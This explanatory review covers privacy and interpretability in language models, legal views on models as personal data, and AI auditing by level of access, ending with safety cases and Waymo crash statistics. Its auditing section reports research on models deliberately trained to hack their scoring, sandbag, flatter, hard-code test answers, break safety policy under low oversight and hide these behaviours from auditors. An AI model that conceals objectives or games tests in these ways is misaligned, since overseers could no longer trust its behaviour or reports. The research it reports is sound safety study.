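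All of these methods start from a passage that someone already knows or suspects the model has memorised. Hakimi and colleagues had to search ten million sentences of training text to find theirs. Inspection helps a developer decide what to edit, but nobody can yet use it to list the people whose details a model has memorised.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes Memorization Sinks, a method of training a model so that developers can later remove what it has memorized. Each training passage activates its own set of neurons, which absorb most of what is specific to that passage. Developers can then remove those neurons with less harm to the rest of the model. The method doesn't help with models already trained in the usual way.

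### Is unlearned data really gone?

"Unlearning" means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The surest method is to train a new model without the data, but this is usually too expensive, so developers edit the existing one. Hakimi and colleagues claim only that their edits stop a model from continuing a given prompt with the memorised text, not that the edits remove the underlying information.

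Inspecting a model's internals can help check whether information has been deleted. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used a leading editing method to delete facts from GPT-J, then recovered them up to 38% of the time. Some of their attacks read the network's intermediate layers and found traces of deleted answers that a test of the final output alone would have missed.

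In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had supposedly removed, then tested them on the others. The facts were independent, so learning some should not have helped with the rest. But the models regained 88% of their original accuracy, which suggests that the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the information. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it this way. Like extraction tests, these checks can show that unlearning failed, but a model that passes them may still contain the data.

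### Traits a model infers about its users

A model can guess a stranger's age or sex from their writing alone. Auditors can test for this by asking the model. *DAIQ* (2025) audits models by their outputs alone, and warns that once a model states a guess about a user, other software may store it in a profile that the user can't inspect or correct. But a guess the model makes may not appear in its answers. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), researchers asked models about a user, and most of the answers that named no group were statements that the model had no access to personal data. The researchers therefore also trained probes to predict the user's age, gender, race and social class from the models' activations.

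Yida Chen and colleagues made this approach well known in 2024 with *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They trained probes to read a user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chatbot, and showed the results to users beside the conversation. Users could also change these inferred attributes, for example by selecting a higher level of education. The dashboard then steered the activations to match, and the chatbot's answers changed.

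A successful probe doesn't show that the model has formed any such impression, because the words of the conversation may give the trait away by themselves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could do with the whole input. If the floor is 0.5, the ceiling 0.8 and the probe scores 0.6, then the probe has recovered only a third of what the model could have added:

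$$\frac{0.6-0.5}{0.8-0.5}\approx 0.33$$

Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, by comparing their results with baselines computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. When the wording of a conversation accounts for a probe's score, the score is weak evidence that the chatbot has inferred its user's demographics. The user's privacy could still be at risk, because anyone with a log of the conversation could make the same prediction without access to the model.

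Models can be poor at guessing people's traits from real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested this with the language model Kimi. On a scale from 0 to 100, Kimi scored 59 for gender, where always guessing the most common group would have scored 50. For education it scored 33, where always guessing the most common level would have scored 60. Probes on two smaller models beat that baseline for most traits, though only in some of the later layers. Inspection found more than asking did, although the comparison is between different models.

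Wrong guesses can do harm too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) used texts that break the usual link between formal writing and age, and six leading models misjudged the author's age. Typical texts would have made the models seem better at judging age, because older people often write more formally.

Researchers can sometimes trace how a model arrives at a guess about a user, which a probe can't do. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a made-up user says they like the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the user's gender. The researchers identified individual neurons that contributed to the answer, including some that respond to words about gender.

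A model that guesses a user's gender may or may not use the guess when nobody has asked about gender. The most direct test is to change only the clue and compare the answers, as in the hiring experiments with matched CVs. This requires only black-box access, but it is harder when the clues are spread over a long conversation, because changing them may also change what the user is asking for. Steering changes the model's activations instead, so the conversation stays the same. But if a researcher pushes the activations further than any real conversation would, the answers may change even though the model normally ignores gender.

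### Explanations that leak training data

Inspecting a model can itself threaten privacy. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) showed that feature attributions can reveal who was in the training data. Training tends to make a model confident on the examples it learns from. A small change to one of these examples hardly affects the output, so gradient-based attribution scores tend to be small and similar. The scores vary more for unfamiliar cases nearer the boundary between two answers. An attacker who sees only the explanation can use that difference to guess whether a person's record was in the training data.

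Explanation methods that alter the input and observe the output, such as LIME, leaked less private information in experiments. Explanations that list the most influential training examples are much worse for privacy, because they disclose those records by design.

If a model was trained with differential privacy, explanations calculated from the model alone have the same privacy guarantee, because it covers anything computed from the model without going back to the training data. A list of influential training examples does require going back to the data, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. For models trained without differential privacy, *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2022) proposes adding noise while calculating each explanation. Each new explanation uses up some of the total privacy allowance, so the method reuses earlier explanations where it can.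 The noise also makes the explanations less accurate. A lender may have to accept this trade-off, since data protection law gives applicants some right to an explanation and also protects the people in the lender's training data.

### When a model itself contains personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people and exempts anonymous information. If a trained model counts as personal data, whoever holds it needs a legal basis for keeping and sharing it, and people may ask to see, correct or erase what it contains about them. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that such requests are difficult to fulfil in practice, because a model might not store a fact about someone as a separate record that anyone could look up.

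Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether models contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority argued that large language models don't store any, so data protection law doesn't cover merely storing one. That December, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national authorities, wrote in its Opinion 28/2024 that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data is insignificant, both through queries and directly from the model.

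Authorities have to decide this case by case, and they may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the measures that count in a developer's favour, and notes that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. Developers tend to describe the matter differently. The VaultGemma team say in a footnote that they mean only that a model can sometimes generate its training data, not that it "contains" a copy of it.

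The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July, give a more detailed test. A conclusion that a model helps someone draw about a person counts against the model's anonymity only if it depends on that person's own data and could affect their rights and interests. If a bank's old loan records show that people with certain features often default, applying this pattern to a new applicant reveals something about her, but it doesn't make the records her personal data. Likewise, if the chatbot guesses from general patterns that a user is pregnant, the guess is her personal data, but it doesn't show that the chatbot contains her data.

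The draft offers three ways to find out where a conclusion came from:

- Ideally, someone traces how the conclusion was drawn.
- If the process is too opaque, they compare results with and without the person's records in the original data.
- If neither is possible, for example because the original data no longer exist, they can show that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge.

The preference for tracing could give interpretability a legal role, because a developer who could follow a model's internal logic would have the best evidence. Nobody can yet do this reliably for large networks. The draft's comparison is close to the one behind differential privacy, and Brännvall and colleagues point out that membership tests also attempt it. An exact comparison would require training a second model without the person's data, which is rarely practical for a large model.

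The draft also says that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do with it. A developer who offers a model only through queries can limit those queries or withdraw the service. Once the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can examine them for as long as they like, and the developer can't take them back.

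These rules may still change. The public consultation was open until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz adds that EU negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws, have also covered the concept of personal data.

Brännvall and colleagues describe a case that the draft leaves open. A company tests a model before release and finds no significant leak across its training records. Later, one person withdraws consent and asks for erasure. The earlier test is weak evidence about any one person, and if the company has deleted its training data, it can no longer compare the model with one trained without that person's data.

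## What auditors gain from access to a model's internals

The company in that case tested its own model. In an audit, someone independent checks a system against standards fixed in advance, with only the access that the developer grants or the law requires. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability from explainability. An outsider can audit an opaque system if its developer has kept good records, but may struggle to audit even a readable model if nobody logged its decisions.

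### One audit from claim to remedy

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the law as a case study. The auditor has to check the tool's outcomes by calculating how often it selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two, and the ratios between those rates.

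The evidence normally comes from the employer's records of past use. Auditors may use test data, such as invented applications, only when there are too few records. They must not infer anyone's race or sex, so the analysis excludes applicants who left those questions blank.

The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant", but they don't specify whether the auditor should presume that a tool complies. Suppose a rule allowed selection rates to differ by two percentage points, and a tool selected 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. If the true gap were exactly two points, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 26% of the time. The auditor couldn't reject either presumption on this evidence, so the tool would pass if presumed compliant and fail if presumed noncompliant. If the tool had assessed 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selected them at these rates, the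 26% would fall to about 2%, and the tool would fail under either presumption.

An employer who expects auditors to presume compliance therefore has a reason to hand over as few records as possible. Cen and Alur also point out that a test can produce statistically significant evidence only against the starting presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, more data won't produce significant evidence of its fairness.

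An employer can't learn from an unequal selection rate what to change, or whether the tool misjudged a particular applicant. Cen and Alur accept that access to internals may reveal more about remedies. For example, the edit that removed the bias in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments required access to activations. But Cen and Alur doubt that the audit itself requires more than black-box access, because this law is about a tool's results and not the reasons for them.

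### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes several levels of access between a chat window and a full copy of the model.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A test it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | Submit one CV under two names |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use those probabilities to guide a search for harmful prompts |
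| De facto white-box | Run any procedure on the model through the developer's systems, without being able to copy the parameters | Train a probe, steer the model or train it further |
| White-box | Inspect, alter and copy the whole model | The same tests, without going through the developer |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, source code, documentation and internal test results | Trace a bias to the data |

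Outside-the-box access is independent of the others. An auditor could read all of a developer's documents without ever querying the model.

Cen and Alur think that would be a bad trade-off. As D'Amour and colleagues found, the same data and training procedure can produce many different models, so only the trained model provides firm evidence of how it behaves. Documents can still reveal a bad decision early. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which favoured posts that made people angry. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula might have asked earlier why the company chose that weighting.

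### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues on much, despite their papers' titles. Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum, but say it reveals nothing about developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. The two groups disagree mainly about what access an auditor should have by default.

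Cen and Alur's case for black-box access is largely practical. Such access exposes few trade secrets and little private data. An auditor can use it before a model's release and test situations that haven't yet arisen. The same test works on any model that takes the same kind of input, so a regulator can standardise it and doesn't need a new method each time a developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the parameters to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component.

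Cen and Alur also argue that this kind of test works better on AI than on people. Hiring managers who know they are being audited can misreport whom they would choose, while they write that a model's answers are guaranteed to reflect how it would behave in practice. This claim is plausible for a fixed scoring formula but too strong for a language model, which may behave differently if it detects a test. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the settings tested. Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation as an open problem.

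Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, as with the harmful rule that was triggered by one input in a million. White-box access gives an auditor better ways to search for failures. Gradients let the auditor calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also alter activations directly. If the model still behaves well, it is probably robust to ordinary inputs too, but a failure is harder to interpret because there may be no real input that produces those activations. Further training can bring out abilities that a developer had only suppressed, as it did with the supposedly unlearned facts in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

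The argument about gradients is weaker than it looks for language models, because an auditor with only black-box access to a model can run white-box searches for attacks on open models and then try the results on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

One example of what interpretability could add to an audit concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but only on the questions the auditor thinks to ask. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activations which kind of user it was talking to, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats them alike. However, a capable model will almost certainly represent a political view that a user has just stated.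 A classifier could then detect that view, and the auditor would still have to find out whether it affects the answers.

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that models or trade secrets might leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. A safe interface is still difficult to design because some intermediate results, such as parameters multiplied by activations, might let someone reconstruct the parameters.

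Casper and colleagues show that deeper access permits more kinds of test. Researchers have begun to study how much more auditors find with those tests by running experiments on planted-behaviour models, which they train to have a known hidden behaviour.

### Searching for hidden objectives

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. One method the researchers introduced, which needs no access to internals, makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. This may bring out things the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

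Four teams are too few to estimate how much each kind of access contributes, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They trained each model from a copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess. The weaker version of this training used only examples of keeping the secret, and the stronger version also penalised examples of confession.

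The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and an attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| Agent's tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a batch of prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
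| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Without it, the three black-box techniques did no better than chat. The agent often neglected these techniques, and in two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it.

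The five white-box tools helped with only some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

In one case, the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. Some of the autoencoder's features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about policy until it found the bias. Two of the black-box tools did better without access to the model's internals, finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

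A tool can reveal the right clue without helping the agent that uses it. For models that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder listed features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Honesty steering misled the agent, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it the tool-to-agent gap. They expect it may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

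The scoring doesn't penalize the agent for nine wrong guesses. A real auditor who accused a developer of nine nonexistent faults would soon lose credibility, so an audit also needs a low rate of false alarms, which this score doesn't measure.

The successful black-box tools also need more access than an ordinary chat window provides. To have the model continue raw text or write the user's message, an auditor must control the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate one speaker from another. This control does not reveal parameters or activations, but a chat interface alone does not provide it.

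### When the model will explain itself

The regulation example illustrates what *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls the elicitation confounder. If an auditor could have learned about a behaviour by asking the model in the right way, a white-box tool that reveals it may only be making up for poor questions. To measure what the internals add, researchers have to compare the tool with good questioning while controlling how truthfully the model answers.

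The team states the point as a bound. Let D be the model's decisions that the auditor has already seen, V the model's explanation of them, and W the output of a white-box tool. The auditor has to predict the model's decision Y on a new case X. If Acc* is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the given information, then

$$0\le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

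I measures how much the tool's output adds to what the auditor already knows about the decision. If the explanation gives the model's whole rule, the auditor can already predict the decision with certainty, so I is zero and the tool can't improve the prediction. On this scale, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides about 0.69 of information, and improving the prediction by five percentage points requires I to be at least 0.005.

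The bound applies to ideal reasoners. A real auditor might benefit from a tool that saves effort without adding information, or do worse with a distracting one, as the agent did with honesty steering.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model given ten facts about a situation might have to decide whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might be to do so when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the ten facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to cite a different rule based on irrelevant facts, and a third received no training in explanation.

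An AI agent received ten randomly chosen decisions by a model and, in most conditions, one additional source of information. It wrote down a guess at the rule behind the decisions, and a second model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the share of the first model's decisions that were predicted correctly.

| Agent's information besides ten decisions | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
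| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching is a gradient-based method that scores how much each fact contributed to the decision. Asking the model worked better than any white-box tool when its explanations were truthful. When they were missing or misleading, gradient-based methods added about three to five points, while sparse autoencoders and the other white-box methods gave no reliable benefit. Language models often explain themselves unfaithfully, so auditors will probably have to work with missing or misleading explanations.

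In the truthful condition, no agent received both an explanation and a white-box tool. The result therefore shows that the explanation alone was more useful than a white-box tool alone, but not whether gradients would have added anything to the explanation.

The advantage of gradients was clearer when Zhong and colleagues scored only whether the agent had identified the right facts. For models with no training in explanation, the agent scored 78.4% with relevance patching, compared with 61.6% with the ten decisions alone. To predict decisions, the agent also has to work out the thresholds. For rules that used four facts, every method predicted only 57% to 61% of decisions correctly.

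To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues checked whether each tool's scores depended on a fact's role in the rule or on which fact it was. Scores from relevance patching depended mostly on whether a fact was part of the rule. Scores from the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict, depended mostly on which fact it was. The logit lens shares this limitation with probes, since a fact can be prominent in a network's activations without affecting the decision.

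The gain from gradients looks smaller when compared with a baseline program that uses no language model and no access to internals. The program searches for decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a majority vote among them. It got 77.1% of decisions right for models without training in explanation and 78.5% for those with misleading explanations, close to the results for relevance patching. Its search was limited to decision trees because every rule was known to be one, an advantage that an auditor of a real model wouldn't have.

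Auditors in the experiment also could not choose their own queries. With ordinary black-box access, an auditor could change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changed, which would show much of what gradients reveal. Gradients should therefore help less when auditors can easily make many queries. In Pando, relevance patching beat decisions alone by about ten points when the agent saw only three decisions, and by less as the number of decisions grew.

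### Biased clinical models

The hidden rules in Pando are artificial, but in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted faults that a medical model might pick up from its training data. They trained each version of Llama-3.1-8B to have one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. In 163 versions, the bias was strong enough for the model to be used.

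An AI auditor began with ten of a model's answers that displayed a bias. It then had 15 turns to question the model, and could use two of them to consult a white-box tool. A judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. The auditor was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. All three white-box tools helped with race, but one of them, honesty steering, lowered the score for age by 0.21 points.

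Some of the models mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in their written reasoning, although the researchers had trained them only to choose answers. The more often a model did this, the better the auditor performed with black-box access (a correlation of 0.79). This fits the argument about elicitation, since the auditor needed the internals least when the model's written reasoning revealed the bias.

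Wang and colleagues are more concerned that planting a behaviour can damage a model, and that the damage can affect which tools appear to work. They compared 80 of the Pando models with the original Gemma model. The Pando models' chat quality was 86% of the original's, and their written reasoning scored only 47% on a measure of how closely it resembled the original's. One model had learned to output a single "yes" or "no" so thoroughly that it gave no reason when asked for one.

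The team then retrained the 80 models on pairs of better and worse answers, a method that preserves more of a model's general ability. The logit lens, one of the tools that had failed in Pando, improved most on the models whose general ability recovered most. Damage to the models' general ability may therefore have caused part of its earlier failure.

Among the clinical models with the racial bias, a white-box tool found more bias-related words in those that kept more medical knowledge. Among those with the gender bias, it found fewer in models that kept better chat quality, so the results don't suggest a simple correction. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that damage alone caused the differences.

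A partial remedy is to average the parameters of the biased model with those of the original. In one model with the age bias, a mixture of 80% biased and 20% original kept the bias at full strength. As the original's share increased, medical accuracy and the naturalness of the written reasoning recovered, but the bias became too weak to use when the biased model's share was 60% or less.

### From planted to natural behaviours

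Planting behaviours in a model lets researchers score an audit, because they know the right answer. They can also repeat the search with different tools and see which ones miss a behaviour they know is there. Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in such a favourable setting are especially informative, because a tool that can't recover a simple planted rule is unlikely to cope with a real model. This is reasonable if planting makes behaviours easier to find. But Wang and colleagues' results for the logit lens suggest that planting can also make them harder to find, so a failure may be due more to damage to the model than to a weakness in the tool.

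Success is also hard to generalise. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, while a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. Their best tool had an additional advantage on models trained on documents because it worked by having them continue text, the form in which they had learned the behaviour. It succeeded in 87% of attempts on the document-trained models that were easier to audit. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, the average success rate across all tools was 22%. Karvonen and colleagues' results on natural behaviours, described earlier, also suggest that success with planted behaviours may not carry over.

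These differences affect how reassuring an audit that finds nothing should be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would catch 87% of such objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.4%, but if it would catch only 22%, the chance is still 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their models best resemble future ones, so an auditor can't yet choose between those figures. Experiments with planted behaviours can't be used to estimate the initial 10% either, because researchers decide how many models receive them.

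An auditor can find out what kinds of behaviour a procedure misses by first testing it on models that have been deliberately given different kinds of behaviour. If the procedure misses most planted biases of one type, its failure to find such a bias in a real model is weak evidence that the bias is absent.

### Who gets access

In the United States, outside auditors' access to the most capable models depends largely on voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that provides for independent external auditors. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the auditors are to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring work as intended. The accord isn't legally binding, doesn't name any auditors and doesn't set detailed technical standards for what they must test.

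Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that in December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January. None of the reported milestones covers access to a model's parameters or activations. An auditor could meet the accord's description by examining only records and procedures.

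On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which assessors may receive saved versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire's agreement explicitly covers analysing model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training.

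Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing whether its models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information supports a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. In thezvi's view, these terms still fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

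Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Hiding the architecture would make some white-box work difficult, because an auditor can't easily trace a computation through layers without knowing how they connect. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval and publicly question any redactions. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access carry out narrower investigations and need approval to publish.

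The companies also choose their auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay one evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Deeper access to a model's internals doesn't solve that problem, and it may make an auditor more dependent on the developer's goodwill.

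The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to show that the systems comply before selling them. In some cases an independent organisation, called a notified body, does the assessment. According to Verma and colleagues, it checks technical documentation and risk management, and runs tests that often include an audit of how the system makes decisions. But the Act doesn't specify techniques for making a model explainable to an auditor, so the assessor and the developer have to work out how far to look inside it.

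## Evidence that a system is safe to use

How closely someone needs to examine a system's internal logic depends on what they have to show. Industries where a failure can kill people often require a safety case, which consists of a claim that the system is safe for a particular use, the evidence for that claim, and an argument connecting the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal practice to British nuclear regulation in 1965. Engineers keep a safety case up to date from early development until they retire the system.

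### Claim, evidence and argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that the claim in a safety case has to be about an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough". "We tested it with the best available methods" doesn't qualify, because a system can pass the best available tests and still be dangerous. A safety case must also state its scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds.

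Developers can make a broad safety claim easier to support by splitting it into narrower claims and giving evidence for each. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for the claim that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. For example, a driverless taxi company might claim that its cars can carry passengers on a city's surface streets without unreasonable risk. To support this, it could argue that its engineers have found the important hazards, that each hazard causes harm rarely enough, and that the company will notice if either claim stops being true.

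Knowing the software's internals could help with all of this, but so could other evidence. Suppose the worry is that a taxi will drive into a lane closed for roadworks.

| Task | What the internals could show | What could stand in for them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the hazard | The software recognises a closure only by orange cones | Trials with many kinds of closure |
| Ruling out the failure | No combination of inputs leads the car into a closed lane | Enough driving without a failure to put a limit on its rate |
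| Investigating an accident | Whether the car failed to detect the barrier or detected it and drove on | Replaying the scene with one detail changed |

Statistics are the weakest substitute for inspection in the middle row, because they can show that a failure is rare but not that it is impossible. Inspection could in principle show that a failure is impossible, but nobody understands a driving network completely enough to do this.

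### Waymo's record on city streets

Doshi-Velez and Kim used the example of a semi-autonomous car to argue that people need explanations, because nobody can list every test such a car should pass. Driverless taxis have since produced a large body of evidence on whether a car can be shown to be safe without explanations. By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

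Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. Its cars had roughly 180 crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer than the approximately 1,020 expected of human drivers. They had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the expected 58. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police records in the same counties, with more weight on the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police.

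Waymo has an interest in the result, but the crash reports and mileage are public, so outsiders can redo the calculation. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered roughly 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average for human drivers includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles tested the part of this objection about old cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, nearly the same as its 92% advantage over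 human drivers in general. The group with newer cars still included distracted drivers.

People don't need to know how the software recognises a cyclist to learn from these records that the cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. This is strong evidence that they don't always need interpretability to establish safety.

But the evidence was available only after the cars had driven the miles. Waymo describes the crash data as retrospective and relies on a safety case to decide whether each new version of its software is safe enough to release.

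### How many miles without a death?

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles don't settle how Waymo compares with human drivers. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn). A company that has had none can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below λ once this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

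Statisticians call this the rule of three. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round number close to the US average, the requirements are:

| Rate the company wants to support | Miles needed without a fatal crash |
| --- | --- |
| The human rate | 300 million |
| Half the human rate | 600 million |
| A tenth of the human rate | 3 billion |

Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short of the first row even with no fatal crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of them apparently its fault. Two, in San Francisco and Arizona, seem to fall within that mileage; the third was in Dallas in August. With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, so Waymo would need 630 million miles to support a claim that its rate is no higher than the human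 rate. Its current mileage supports only a rate below about 2.3 per 100 million miles.

The human crash rate includes drivers who were not at fault, so an analyst who leaves out crashes that Waymo didn't cause would have to remove those drivers too for a fair comparison.

The comparison also depends on which human crash rate is used. Waymo points out that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should compare its rate with the human rate for crashed vehicles. For fatal crashes, counting vehicles would raise the human rate above one per 100 million miles and reduce the distance a system must drive to show that it matches that rate.

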